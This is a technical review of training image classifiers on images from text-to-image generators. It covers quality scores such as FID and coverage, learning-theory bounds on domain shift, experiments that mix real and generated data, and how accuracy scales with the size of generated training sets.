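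A small trial run can compare prompts and guidance scales, ideally on a few labelled target photos, but one that is too small can understate the differences between them. Models trained on 125 generated images per class, made with class-name prompts, scored 22.3% on ImageNet-V2 at guidance scale 2 and 20.6% at scale 7.5. With 500 images per class the scores were 33.8% and 23.4%, and with 4,000 they were 44.3% and 25.8%.

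## How generated images differ from real ones, and why quality scores miss it

When the prompts are plain class names, several recent text-to-image models produce much worse training images than the first Stable Diffusion, even though recent models generate more realistic pictures and follow their prompts more closely.

*When Pretty Isn't Useful* compares 13 open generators from 2022 to 2025. Researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence used each one to generate 500 images for each of 200 ImageNet classes, or 100,000 images per generator, at a guidance scale of 2. They then trained a separate ResNet-50 on each generator's images alone and tested it on real ImageNet photos. The same network trained on 100,000 real photos scored 73.0%. The table lists ten of the generators, roughly from oldest to newest. The last column gives each classifier's accuracy on new images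 from the generator that supplied its training set.

| Generator | Accuracy on real photos | Accuracy on its own kind |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 45.5 | 79.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 30.5 | 51.6 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 30.5 | 83.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 39.4 | 92.6 |
| Flux-dev | 19.3 | 95.5 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 38.9 | 94.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 28.2 | 77.6 |
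| Sana | 22.1 | 97.3 |
| Lumina 2.0 | 24.7 | 93.3 |
| Qwen-Image | 9.9 | 97.9 |

The other three, fast versions that need only four denoising steps, scored between 10.3% and 16.1%, each below its slower counterpart. No later model matched Stable Diffusion 1.5, though the decline over time wasn't steady, since Stable Diffusion 3 did better than XL.

The last column rules out poor training as the cause, because the classifier trained on Qwen-Image recognised almost every new Qwen-Image picture but hardly any real photos.

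Object detection and segmentation showed the same pattern in a smaller test with five of the generators. A segmentation network reached an mIoU of 75.2 when trained on real photos, 49.3 when trained on images from Stable Diffusion 1.5, and 12.6 when trained on images from Qwen-Image. SAM 3, a segmentation model, labeled both the training and test images, so these scores measure agreement with SAM 3 rather than with human annotators.

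### Texture and fine detail

The researchers looked for the cause by removing one kind of information at a time from both the training and the test images. If generated images then work more nearly as well as real ones for training, the removed information was probably part of the problem.

Converting every image to a depth map, an estimate of how far away each point is, removes texture. A depth map of a dog keeps the outline but loses the fur. This conversion narrowed the gap between generated and real training images. The opposite test used BagNet, a classifier that sees an image only in patches of 9 × 9 pixels, which can show some fur but not a whole dog. The gap was wider with BagNet.

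Filtering gave a similar result. A low-pass filter keeps gradual changes in brightness and colour, while a high-pass filter keeps only fine detail such as edges and grain. The gap was about the same with low-pass images as with ordinary ones, and larger with high-pass images.

Some of the damage comes from the autoencoder, the part of a latent diffusion model that compresses images and expands them again, rather than from generating a new picture. To measure the autoencoder's effect separately, the researchers passed their real photos through it, trained a model on the results and tested it on real photos that had not gone through an autoencoder.

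| Autoencoder applied to real training photos | Ordinary images | Coarse content only | Fine detail only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0 | 64.5 | 51.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 70.5 | 63.1 | 37.6 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 69.7 | 62.8 | 37.1 |
| Flux | 70.6 | 63.4 | 37.7 |

Compression lowered the classifier's accuracy by about 14 points when it had only fine detail to work with, but by no more than about 3 points on ordinary images. Compression therefore explains little of the gap between 73.0% and 45.5%. It also doesn't explain why newer generators do worse, because the autoencoders of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Flux did about equally well.

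The loss of fine detail probably matters more when the target condition is a new camera or scanner, because the device's noise and sharpening are fine detail. It should also affect edited photos, since SDEdit and inpainting with Stable Diffusion pass the whole picture through the autoencoder. Yeo and colleagues pasted the object's original pixels back at the end, which repairs the object but not the background.

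### A narrow range of pictures

Given a bare class name, newer generators tend to put the object in the centre of the frame, in front of a blurred or plain background. Density and coverage measure how far such a set falls short of the variety in real photos. Both start by drawing a neighbourhood around each real image in a feature space, reaching as far as its k-th nearest real neighbour. Then

coverage = share of real images with at least one generated image in their neighbourhood

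density = (1 / k) × average number of neighbourhoods that a generated image falls into

Suppose k is 1 and there are five real goldfish photos, two taken in bowls and three in ponds. Ten generated images all show bowls. Five fall in one bowl photo's neighbourhood and five in the other's. Density is 1, which is what a fresh set of real photos would score on average. But coverage is only 2/5, because no generated image falls in the neighbourhood of a pond photo.

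Both scores come from CLIP features. Accuracy on real photos rose with coverage and fell with density. Many of the worst sets, like the goldfish bowls, had high density and low coverage. Stable Diffusion XL, Stable Diffusion 2.1 and Sana scored low on both, which means that many of their images were not close to the real photos. For XL, this fits its tendency to produce art-like pictures when the prompt doesn't specify a style.

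Detailed captions helped a great deal. GPT-4.1-nano described each real training photo in two or three sentences, and each prompt combined the class name with one of these descriptions. Coverage rose and density fell, most of all for the generators that had done worst with class names alone. But captions hardly improved results on small patches or high-pass images, because a prompt that puts a goldfish in a pond doesn't correct how the generator draws its scales.

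The researchers also tried using only 100 captions per class and generating five images from each. The generators that benefited most from captions also lost the most from this restriction. Their variety seems to come mainly from different prompts rather than from repeated sampling of the same prompt.

The accuracies in the first table therefore come from the simplest prompts, and a careful user could do better. Some class names in the test, such as "crane", "chest" and "nail", are also ambiguous, but this can't be the main problem, because a classifier trained on real photos recognised the generated images comparatively well. The single guidance scale is a more serious limitation. Fan and colleagues found that the best setting differs between generators, so a scale of 2 may have suited some of the 13 generators better than others. The comparison also left out closed models, and its newest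 generator dates from August 2025.

The captions, like Fan and colleagues', described the photos that the generated images were meant to replace, so they couldn't add a condition missing from those photos. The experiment didn't test the model on a missing condition either, since all the test photos came from ordinary ImageNet.

The study gives a good reason not to choose a generator by how its images look or by its benchmark scores. GenEval checks whether a picture has the colours, positions and number of objects named in the prompt. With class-name prompts, generators with higher GenEval scores tended to produce training sets that led to lower accuracy. The same was true of generators with higher CLIP scores for similarity between image and prompt.

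### What FID measures

The usual score for a set of generated images is the Fréchet Inception Distance. It uses Inception, a classifier trained on ImageNet, to turn every image into 2,048 numbers. It then summarises the real set by the mean m and covariance matrix C of these numbers, does the same for the generated set, and compares the two:

FID = ‖m_real − m_gen‖² + Tr(C_real + C_gen − 2(C_real C_gen)^½)

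The first term measures how far apart the centres of the two sets are. The second term measures how differently the sets spread out. Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

With one feature instead of 2,048, the formula becomes (m_real − m_gen)² + (s_real − s_gen)², where s is the standard deviation. Suppose the real images have mean 0 and standard deviation 2. A generated set with the right mean but half the spread lacks variety, and its FID is 1. A set with the right spread but a mean that is off by 1 looks systematically wrong, and its FID is also 1. Shmelkov, Schmid and Alahari (2018) made the general point in *How good is my GAN?* that a bad FID can mean unrealistic images or repetitive ones, and that a user can't tell which from the score alone.

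FID is also computed without labels. If someone swapped the labels "cat" and "dog" throughout a generated set, its FID would stay the same, but a classifier trained on the set would learn the wrong label for both animals.

Image changes that hardly matter to people can greatly alter the Inception features used to compute FID. In *Benchmarking the Alignment of Data-Quality Metrics, Human Judgment and Land-Cover Segmentation Performance*, Çağlar and Temizel (2026) tested this with real satellite images of Türkiye. Random rotations, with slight shifts and rescaling, raised FID from 2.1 to 36.5. People shown an image and its rotated copy still recognised them as the same scene 94% of the time, compared with 97% for unaltered pairs.

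Images with a very poor FID can still be good training data. In *The Beauty or the Beast* (2023), Xing, Nan and colleagues trained a classifier on photos of stained tissue. Ordinary augmentation by flipping, rotating and changing contrast produced images with an FID of 186 and raised accuracy by 4.1 points. Images from the best of three generators had a better FID, 63, but raised accuracy by only 3.6 points.

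The choice of reference images is the biggest problem in scoring images of a missing condition, as it is for filters that compare generated images with real ones. Even a perfect set of night photos gets a poor FID when measured against clear-day photos. In the satellite study, real images of California and Nevada had a worse FID (28.7) against training images of Türkiye than imitations of Turkish landscapes by the generator StyleGAN3 (16.9). Someone using this score to choose training data for a model meant for California would pick the imitations.

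FID is more informative when the reference images come from the target. Çağlar and Temizel also trained segmentation models on European images and tested them in three places. The average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 83.0 in Europe, 66.2 in California and Nevada, and 58.3 in South Korea. FID between the training images and each test set rose as F1 fell, from 0.4 to 20.4 to 41.6. People rated the Korean images as more realistic than the Californian ones, so their ratings did not follow the same order.

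### Testing images by training on them

A more direct way to judge generated images is to train a classifier on them and test it on real photos. Shmelkov and colleagues called the resulting accuracy GAN-train. They paired it with GAN-test, the accuracy of a classifier trained on real photos and tested on generated ones. A generator that produced the same perfect goldfish image every time would score very well on GAN-test but very badly on GAN-train.

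They also used GAN-train to estimate how many distinct images a generated set is equivalent to. They trained classifiers on smaller and smaller samples of real photos until accuracy fell to the GAN-train level. For instance, if a classifier trained on 100,000 generated images is no more accurate than one trained on 5,000 real photos, the generated set is equivalent to about 5,000 photos.

Ravuri and Vinyals (2019), in *Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models*, applied GAN-train to the full ImageNet with the best generators of the time, replacing every training photo with a generated image of the same class. Their name for the measure, the Classification Accuracy Score, is now common. A ResNet-50 trained on images from BigGAN-deep, which had an FID of 11.8, scored 42.7%. With images from VQ-VAE-2, a different type of generator, the classifier scored 54.8%, even though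 VQ-VAE-2 had a much worse FID of 38.1. The accuracy for each class also shows which classes a generator draws badly.

Testing a classifier trained on real photos on generated images can be a useful check, though it mostly measures whether the classifier can recognise the images. *CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) generated images of 100 ImageNet classes to test classifiers, not to train them. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet recognised 68% of the images from plain Stable Diffusion, which had an FID of 33.8. When textual inversion was first applied to real ImageNet photos of each class, the classifier recognised 74% and FID fell to 27.1. Both scores improved, but neither measures how well the images would work for training.

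*Improving the Effectiveness of Deep Generative Data* (Wang, Schmedding and Huber, 2023) compared two generators trained on CIFAR-10 and found that the one whose images were easier for a classifier to recognise produced worse training data. A classifier trained on real photos recognised 98.7% of the images from StyleGAN-XL, a GAN, and 93.5% of those from LSGM, a diffusion model. Training on the StyleGAN-XL images gave 78.9% accuracy on real photos, compared with 85.6% for the LSGM images.

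One proposed explanation is that generators tend to leave out unusual combinations, such as a dog in a red hat, so their images form an easier version of the real dataset. Some evidence came from sorting the LSGM images by the error they caused in a classifier trained on real photos. Adding the harder half to the real data raised accuracy by 0.7 points, compared with 0.2 for the easier half.

### Which scores agree with training

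The next table compares pairs of generated sets. The last two columns give accuracy or F1, in percent, on real images for models trained only on generated ones. The plankton row comes from *Multimodal Taxonomic Conditioning for Generative Plankton Imagery* (Ivanova, Göksu and Pugeault, 2026), which compares its generator with two earlier ones.

| Real data | Lower FID | Higher FID | Score, lower-FID set | Score, higher-FID set |
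|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | BigGAN-deep, 11.8 | VQ-VAE-2, 38.1 | 42.7 | 54.8 |
| ImageNet, 10% sample | ADM, 4.9 | StyleGAN-XL, 5.3 | 43.8 | 31.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSGM, 16.6 | StyleGAN-XL, 33.0 | 85.6 | 78.9 |
| Plankton | New generator, 19.2 | FineDiffusion, 22.4 | 66.4 | 60.3 |
| Land cover | StyleGAN3, 16.9 | U-Net GAN, 72.2 | 73.2 | 54.3 |

The set with the lower FID was better in four of the five pairs, so the score is useful, but it is a poor indicator of how much better one set is than another. On the ImageNet sample, a gap of 0.4 in FID went with a gap of 12 points in accuracy, while on CIFAR-10 a gap of 16 in FID went with only 7 points.

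The score also depends on which images it is computed from. The published FIDs of the two CIFAR-10 generators were 1.94 for LSGM and 1.85 for StyleGAN-XL, so a user relying on them would choose StyleGAN-XL, the worse generator. The values in the table come from the sets Wang and colleagues trained on, after they had discarded images a classifier was unsure about.

Wang and colleagues found recall more informative than precision, density or coverage. Recall resembles coverage, but it uses neighbourhoods around the generated images and is the share of real images that fall inside them. Precision is the share of generated images that fall in the neighbourhoods of real ones. On CIFAR-10, LSGM had a recall of 0.65 and a precision of 0.66, while StyleGAN-XL had 0.34 and 0.75, and LSGM's images gave better classifiers. On datasets of birds and flowers, the set with higher recall and lower precision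 also gave better classifiers.

The evidence is thin because it rests on a handful of pairs, and FID also ranked the same one higher in each pair. On the ImageNet sample, the recalls were 0.61 and 0.58, which hardly suggests a 12-point difference. In the tissue experiment of Xing and colleagues, recall ranked the three generators by how much they helped the classifier, but on chest X-rays it didn't.

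Recall and the coverage results in *When Pretty Isn't Useful* both suggest that a score measuring how much of the real variety a set contains is probably the best single choice for comparing sets before training. FID can help reject clearly bad sets, especially when they come from generators of the same type. For a missing condition, both scores need reference photos of that condition.

### When generated images join real ones

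Most users add generated images to real data, which makes the scores harder to interpret. Çağlar and Temizel report that segmentation models reached an F1 of 76.5 when trained on data with an FID of 2.1, and 77.6 when trained on data with an FID of 21.3. The first set contained only real images, and the second contained the same images plus an equal number from the U-Net GAN. Because the second set was twice as large, the comparison doesn't show that images with a worse FID make better training data.

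The study does show that judging a generator by training a model only on its images can mislead. The U-Net GAN's images were by far the worst replacement for real data, with an F1 of 54.3, but adding them to the real images helped about as much as adding StyleGAN3's (F1 of 77.6 and 77.7). The Classification Accuracy Score can also overrate a generator. One that copied its training photos would get a perfect score but add nothing to them.

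Training on images from different generators can also give similar results. For plankton, Ivanova and colleagues added generated images to 58 rare classes until each had 100 images. F1 was 86.7 with their generator and 87.6 with FineDiffusion, compared with 87.5 when they duplicated real images and 86.9 with no additions. On chest X-rays, Xing and colleagues found that images with a worse FID appeared to help more (lower is better). Images with an FID of 45.6, all of which two experts identified as fake, raised accuracy by 1.0 points, while images with an FID of 9.9 lowered it by 1.9 points, though neither change was statistically significant.

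The most thorough comparison of quality scores is *Evaluating Synthetic Skin Lesion Images for Classifier Training* by Kumarasinghe, Bui and Ghanbarzadeh (2026). They generated 275,472 images with 16 combinations of guidance scale and training length. For each of 16 quality scores, they used the score to select 8,012 images, trained a classifier on them and tested it on real photos. They measured each classifier's F2, averaged over seven types of lesion. F2 is a version of F1 that gives more weight to finding every case of a disease.

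FID was the best of the 16 scores, with an average F2 of 0.511, compared with 0.475 for random selection and 0.542 for real photos. Computing it from DINOv2 features instead of Inception features lowered the result to 0.485. Of the 12 scores that rate images one at a time, 11 did worse than random selection, but the researchers could run each of these only once, so small differences may be chance.

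The average hides large differences between diseases. For vascular lesions, selecting by FID raised F2 from 0.548 to 0.680. It gave no measurable advantage for dermatofibroma, the rarest type, where F2 was 0.137 with FID and 0.156 with random selection. Computing FID separately for each disease wouldn't have been practical, because a reliable covariance matrix needs roughly 2,048 images and six of the seven types had fewer than 900 real ones.

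The generator setting with the best FID also produced the images closest to individual training photos. This raises a privacy concern for medical data, though its images were about as close to the training photos as new real photos were.

Kumarasinghe and colleagues then added generated images to the real training images and tested classifiers on a separate set of real photos. Swin-B had an F2 score of 0.515 with real images alone, 0.556 with randomly chosen generated images added, and 0.570 with generated images chosen by FID. The corresponding scores for ResNet-50 were 0.558, 0.547 and 0.558. Both sets of generated images improved Swin-B, but neither improved ResNet-50. No score computed from the images alone could have predicted this difference.

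As a final test, the user therefore has to train their own classifier on the real images, with and without the generated ones, and compare the two versions on real labelled photos from the target condition. The test is worth repeating with several random selections of generated images. In the skin-lesion experiment, the standard deviation between random selections was 0.021, more than half of FID's advantage over random selection. Training is slower than computing FID but need not be expensive. In 2019, Ravuri and Vinyals needed ten hours and about $15 to train an ImageNet classifier on generated images and test it.

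## What theory says about when training on generated images transfers

Testing whether a model trained on generated images works in the target condition requires labelled photos of that condition. Learning theorists have studied what a user can conclude without such photos. Their results help explain when generated images work, though the guarantees are weak.

### Three sources of error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound for classifiers that learn from one distribution, the source, and have to work on another, the target. Here the source would be the generated images and the target would be, say, real night photos. For a task with two classes, the bound is

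target error ≤ source error + ½d + λ

The source error is the classifier's error on new generated images.

The second term, ½d, compares how often two classifiers of a given type disagree on generated images with how often they disagree on real ones. It is the largest difference for any pair. If two classifiers disagree on 2% of generated night scenes but on 30% of real ones, ½d is at least 0.28. Training on the generated scenes could produce either classifier, and at least one of them must be wrong on 15% or more of the real ones.

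The third term, λ, is the lowest total error (on source plus target) that any single classifier of that type can reach. It is large when the labels conflict. Suppose the task is to tell gulls from terns, half the prompts ask for gulls, and the generator produces a tern for a tenth of those. Then 5% of the generated images have the wrong label. A classifier that recognises terns correctly will disagree with those labels, so λ is about 0.05, however many images the user generates.

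The proof compares the trained classifier with the one that achieves λ. On target images, the trained classifier's error is at most the other classifier's error plus the rate at which the two disagree. On source images, the disagreement rate is at most the sum of their errors, and on target images it is at most ½d higher than on source images. If the source error is 3%, ½d is 0.10 and λ is 0.05, the target error is at most 18%.

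A user can estimate d from unlabelled images by training another classifier to tell generated images from real target ones. If that classifier's error on a balanced set is e, then ½d is roughly 1 − 2e, though the exact version uses a richer family of classifiers. If the classifier is only guessing, e is 0.5 and the distance is 0. If its error is 10%, ½d is 0.8, and the bound allows a target error above 80%, which is worse than guessing. The bound is therefore useless when a network can easily recognise the generated images, even if training on them works well.

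Ben-David and colleagues also considered users who have a few labelled target images. Giving those images more weight reduces the effect of the mismatch, but makes the classifier depend more on a small sample. The best weight depends on the distance and the size of both sets, and pooling all the images may not produce that weight. Abdel-Azim and colleagues also warn that treating synthetic data as real observations can bias an analysis.

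### When generated images cover the real ones

*When Does Training on synthetic data provably work?* (Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk, 2026) splits the problem by how much of the real distribution the generator covers. It assumes two classes and the same labelling rule for real and generated images, so its results don't account for wrong labels.

In the best case, the generator produces every kind of image that occurs in reality, and none is too much rarer than in real data. Suppose foggy scenes make up 10% of real photos but 1% of generated images, and no other kind is more under-represented. Then the average excess loss on real photos is at most ten times that on generated images, so the usual learning rates carry over with a larger constant. In one bound, the error above the best possible falls roughly as n^(−1/4), where n is the number of generated images, so halving it takes about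 sixteen times as many images. The error stops falling when it reaches a floor set by what the network can represent.

Odunlami and colleagues checked this with points in a plane. The "real" points came from a ring and the "generated" ones from a disc that covered the ring. Across 100 training runs with each kind of data, networks trained on the disc improved almost as fast as those trained on the ring. The disc-trained networks' results varied much more when the training set was small, because few of the disc's points may fall in the ring. The researchers therefore recommend using many more generated examples than would be needed with real data.

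Nobody can check full coverage for photos, and it can easily fail. A GAN, for example, makes each image from a fairly short list of random numbers, so its possible outputs probably form only a thin slice of all possible images. It is less clear whether this is also true of diffusion models.

### When they miss some or all of them

If the generator misses part of the real distribution, error on generated images gives no guarantee about the missing part. Suppose 20% of real photos show night scenes and the generator never produces one. A flexible enough network could label every night photo wrongly and every other image correctly, real or generated, for an error of 20% on real photos. Another network could label every image correctly, including the night photos. A user couldn't distinguish the two networks even with infinitely many generated images. If the generator misses the whole real distribution,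 the real error can approach 100%.

Training doesn't usually find the worst network. The network it finds depends on the architecture, the starting weights, the optimiser and which images are missing. In another test with points in a plane, Odunlami and colleagues gradually moved the training disc away from the test disc. When they moved it parallel to the boundary between the two classes, the typical network still did well above chance after the discs stopped overlapping. When they moved it across the boundary, one class disappeared from the training set and accuracy fell abruptly to chance. At one intermediate position, accuracy ranged from the best possible to chance, depending on the run. With photos, a user rarely knows which kind of move a new condition resembles.

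### Why a small distance is not enough

Generated images that are extremely close to real ones are not necessarily safe to train on. A common measure of closeness is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance the images of one distribution would have to move to turn it into the other. Two distributions can be extremely close by this measure and still have no images in common.

Suppose one corner pixel has an even brightness value in every real photo and an odd one in every generated image, and the images otherwise match. The Wasserstein distance between the two sets is tiny, because changing that pixel by one level turns one set into the other. But if a classifier gives the right answer when the pixel is odd and the wrong answer when it is even, its error is 0% on generated images and 100% on real ones. A low FID doesn't rule out this failure either, because FID is a squared Wasserstein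 distance between two simplified summaries of the image features.

The classifier in this example changes its answer because of an invisible difference. A smoothness requirement called a Lipschitz condition rules this out. Under it, a network's scores for two images can differ by at most L times the distance between them. Suppose a positive score means "gull", a generated image scores 3, and L is 2. Then every image less than 1.5 away also has a positive score.

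If the true labelling rule is smooth too, each correctly classified generated image has a small ball around it in which both the right answer and the network's answer stay the same. Odunlami and colleagues proved that the network's error on real images exceeds the best possible error by at most the share of real images that lie outside all these balls. This bound holds even if no real image exactly matches a generated one. A small Wasserstein distance also gives a guarantee under such conditions, but a lower L makes it harder for the network to fit the data.

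The balls are probably very small for ordinary networks, since the adversarial attacks that Singh and colleagues tried cut accuracy severely with tiny changes to each image. The theorem also depends on how smooth the true labelling rule is, which nobody knows for photos.

### A classifier built to fail on real photos

Odunlami and colleagues tested whether such failures can occur with modern generators. They took 10,400 ImageNet photos of four kinds of big cat and four kinds of bear, captioned each photo with a vision-language model, and used the captions as prompts. FLUX.2 dev, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and Qwen-Image each recreated the full set, and the slower HunyuanImage 3.0 recreated 1,000 photos, giving 32,200 images in total.

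They then trained a classifier on generated images with correct labels and real photos with inverted labels. In the most extreme result, its error was 0.5% on generated images and 99.25% on real photos, so testing it only on generated images would have missed the failure.

If the generated images had covered the real photos, the correct and inverted labels would have conflicted, and no network could have fit both on a large enough set. A second network, trained to tell real photos from generated images, also succeeded almost every time. The two results suggest that the distributions barely overlap. They don't show that the generators left out particular poses or scenes, because a network could separate the images by fine detail alone.

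Nobody would train a classifier this way by accident, and ordinary training gave much better results in the same paper. The researchers trained 90 networks from 14 families, including convolutional networks and transformers, on generated images alone. For each generator, networks with lower error on generated images also tended to have lower error on real photos. The relationship was strongest for Qwen-Image, where error on generated images accounted for 92% of the variation in real error (r² = 0.92).

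That is reassuring for someone choosing between networks trained on the same generator's images. But some of the correlation probably arises because a weak network does badly on everything. We also can't infer much from the correlation about the size of the gap, which was very large for Qwen-Image in the class-name experiment described earlier. The correlation doesn't help in choosing a generator either, because in that experiment high accuracy on a generator's own images often went with low accuracy on real ones.

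### Weighing a larger training set against a worse one

Most users add generated images to real ones. Kua and Song (2026), in *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data*, derived a bound for this case, in which the generator learns only from the classifier's own training set. It therefore contributes no knowledge from the web. With n real images and α generated images for each real one, the bound is

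excess error ≲ (2α / (1 + α)) · M · TV + M · √(ln(1/δ) / ((1 + α)n)) + other terms

The excess error is the classifier's error minus the lowest error its type of network could reach. M is the largest possible loss, which is 1 when each mistake counts as one error (the 0-1 loss), and δ is the probability that the bound fails. TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the real and generated distributions assign to the same set of labelled images. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap, as in the corner-pixel example.

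Adding generated images increases the first term and reduces the second. The other terms measure the classifier's error on its training set, how much the classifier changes when one training image changes, and how strongly the generated images depend on individual real ones.

With 10,000 real images, no generated images, the 0-1 loss and δ = 0.05, the second term is √(2.996 / 10,000), or about 0.0173. Adding 10,000 generated images reduces it by about 0.005, to √(2.996 / 20,000), or 0.0122. With this equal mix, the first term is exactly the total variation distance, so if the other terms are ignored, the bound improves only when that distance is below about 0.005. With 80,000 generated images, the limit is about 0.0065.

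With 100 real images, the TV limit for doubling the set would be ten times higher, about 0.05. Generated images should therefore help most when real ones are scarce. But a generator trained on 100 images will be worse, so TV is likely to be higher too.

The symbol ≲ means "at most, up to a constant factor", so these thresholds are only illustrations. They are also far stricter than what happens in practice. If a network can separate real from generated images almost perfectly, as in the big-cat experiment, the TV is close to 1 and the bound is not useful.

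A second result, which doesn't depend on the distance between real and generated data, is that adding generated images can't reduce the error by more than the excess error of the classifier trained on real images alone. So a classifier that is already close to the best of its type has little to gain.

### Who gained and who lost

Kua and Song trained four generators from scratch: a diffusion model, a closely related score-based model, a flow-matching model, and a variational autoencoder (VAE), an older design that makes blurrier images. They tested four classifiers on six datasets of small images: CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (photos in 10 and 100 classes), and one each of handwritten digits, clothing, skin lesions and blood cells.

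The total variation distance (TV) between real and generated images couldn't be measured directly, so the study estimated a minimum for it. If a classifier gets 10% of real photos wrong and 40% of generated images wrong, TV must be at least 0.30. The estimate for each generator was the largest such gap among 36 classifiers.

The table shows percent accuracy on CIFAR-100 with one added image per real image. The last column is for ordinary augmentation, where the added images are randomly altered copies of real ones.

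| Classifier | Real only | VAE | Diffusion | Score-based | Flow matching | Ordinary augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 76.7 | 72.6 | 75.9 | 75.9 | 74.9 | 76.9 |
| Vision transformer | 58.7 | 59.0 | 63.1 | 63.1 | 62.4 | 61.3 |
| Swin-T | 58.7 | 58.6 | 63.9 | 64.5 | 63.0 | 61.4 |
| ConvNeXt-V2 | 41.9 | 42.5 | 47.3 | 51.4 | 49.6 | 46.6 |
| Estimated minimum TV | – | 0.70 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.16 | – |

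Both patterns fit the theory. The VAE, which had by far the largest estimated distance, helped least, and ResNet-18, the most accurate classifier, lost accuracy with every generator. But the simplified bound would have predicted no gains. With the 45,000 CIFAR-100 training images used here, it predicts a gain only if TV is below about 0.0024, and the lowest estimate is more than 30 times that.

With only a fifth of the real images, ResNet-18 had more room to improve. Images from the score-based generator raised its accuracy from 51.1% to 55.4%, although the generator's estimated minimum distance had grown from 0.08 to 0.31. Ordinary augmentation did slightly better, at 55.6%.

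The comparison with "real only" overstates the benefit of the generated images, because the real-only classifiers trained for half as many steps. Ordinary augmentation is the fairer baseline because it got the same number of steps as the generated images. ConvNeXt-V2's best gain in the table falls from 9.5 points over real only to 4.9 over ordinary augmentation.

With eight generated images per real one, ConvNeXt-V2 reached 66.4%, a rise of more than 24 points, but it also trained for nine times as many steps. Kua and Song report that ordinary augmentation achieved most of the largest gains when training ran for the same number of steps.

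On CIFAR-10, the same three weaker classifiers gained accuracy and ResNet-18 again lost a little. On blood cells, images from the score-based and flow-matching generators raised accuracy slightly. Generated clothing images made little difference. Most of the generated digits slightly lowered accuracy, while ordinary augmentation raised it for all four classifiers.

The results on the digits are also a reason to prefer the estimated distance over FID. The VAE had the worst FID, at 20.9, compared with 3.0 to 8.0 for the others. But its estimated minimum TV was 0.03, and its images did less harm than those of the diffusion and score-based models, whose estimates were 0.13 and 0.14. However, accuracy differed by only fractions of a percentage point.

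Results were least predictable for skin lesions. With eight generated images added per real one, the diffusion model lowered the vision transformer's accuracy from 77.6% to 72.6%. The score-based model raised ResNet-18's accuracy from 78.4% to 82.8%, even though ResNet-18 was already the best of the four classifiers. For the other three, ordinary augmentation beat every generator.

One type of lesion makes up 67% of the real images, but all the added sets contained equal numbers of each type. That difference alone puts the total variation distance (TV) between the real and added images above 0.5, for ordinary augmentation as well as for the generators. Ordinary augmentation still helped, so a large distance doesn't always mean that the added images will do harm.

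These bounds suggest that gains shrink as the generator gets worse or the classifier gets better, but they can't predict how large a gain will be, or even whether a particular set of images will help. Part of the apparent link between distance and gain may be an artefact, because Kua and Song calculated both from some of the same test errors.

Their tests, like the big-cat experiment, used real photos from the same source as the original training photos. Neither study tested a missing condition.

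### How many generated images to add under a shift

Shidani, Farghly and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Real Data*, do include a change of condition. They give the generated images a weight w in training and the real source images a weight of 1 − w. In simplified form, their bound is

target error ≲ lowest possible error + w · c · W(target, generated) + (1 − w) · c · W(target, source) + (1 − w) · sampling term

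W is the Wasserstein distance, c is a constant, and the sampling term reflects how much the classifier depends on the particular real images in its training set. If the generated images are closer to the target than the real source images are, they should get more weight. If they are farther away, extra weight helps only as long as it reduces the sampling term by more than it increases the mismatch. In that case, error first falls and then rises as the share of generated images grows.

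The theorem requires smooth classifiers, so a Wasserstein distance is enough. It also requires the generated images to be fairly close to the real source images, which is a problem when the target condition looks very different from the source, as night does from day.

Shidani and colleagues worked out the best number of generated examples for kernel regression, a simpler model. This number grows more slowly than the number of real examples: with ten times as many real examples, it is only about six times as large. If the generator is perfect, there is no limit on how many generated examples are useful.

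The researchers tested the theory on outlining multiple sclerosis lesions in brain scans. In the first experiment, all the images came from one research organisation. They added between 0.25 and 8 generated images per real one. The error was lowest at about two generated images per real one and rose beyond that, whereas adding more real scans kept reducing it.

In the second experiment, the real training scans came from another organisation, while the test scans and the generator's training data still came from the first. Good generated scans clearly improved the results. When the researchers degraded the generated scans, adding more real scans from the other organisation could work better. But the generator had learned from many real scans from the first organisation, so the experiment doesn't show what to expect when such scans are unavailable.

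From these results they suggest using one to two generated images per real one. The formula behind that advice is sensitive to how pixel values are scaled. With the original values it gave a ratio of 1.96, close to the best one observed, but after the usual rescaling it gave 0.12.

The ratio doesn't carry over to Kua and Song's experiments either. On CIFAR-100, ConvNeXt-V2 was still improving at eight generated images per real one, partly because it was training for longer. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 did worse at every ratio with all three of the better generators. A user would do better to try several ratios and compare the results on real validation photos.

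## What happens as generated training sets grow

A generator can produce as many images as the user is willing to pay for, so the user needs to know how much each further batch will help. For real data, researchers often describe this with a scaling law, in which a model's error falls as a power of the number of training images D:

error = c / Dᵏ

Doubling D multiplies the error by 2⁻ᵏ, so the error falls faster when the exponent k is larger. Suppose a classifier trained on a million images gets 40% of photos wrong. If k is 0.3, adding a second million lowers the error to 32.5%, and halving the error takes about ten times as many images. If k is 0.1, the second million lowers it only to 37.3%, and halving it takes 1,024 times as many images, or about a billion.

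### From thousands of images to hundreds of millions

In 2023, Fan and colleagues trained classifiers only on Stable Diffusion images, in sets of 125,000 to 64 million, and measured the loss on real ImageNet photos. The loss followed a power law up to about 4 million images, with a smaller exponent than for training on real photos, and then the curve flattened. They suspected that the network, a ViT-B, was too small to use more data. A larger network, ViT-L, roughly followed the power law up to 8 million images.

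The table shows the percentage accuracy of the same kind of classifier on two shifted test sets. The captions describe real ImageNet photos, and the templates include phrases such as "a sketch of a".

| Training images | V2, real photos | V2, from captions | R, real photos | R, from templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125,000 | 36.3 | 22.5 | 14.6 | 18.5 |
| 500,000 | 55.7 | 36.7 | 27.3 | 40.3 |
| 1 million | 66.7 | 45.3 | 40.3 | 52.9 |
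| 4 million | – | 52.7 | – | 66.4 |
| 16 million | – | 54.8 | – | 68.8 |
| 64 million | – | 55.0 | – | 69.3 |

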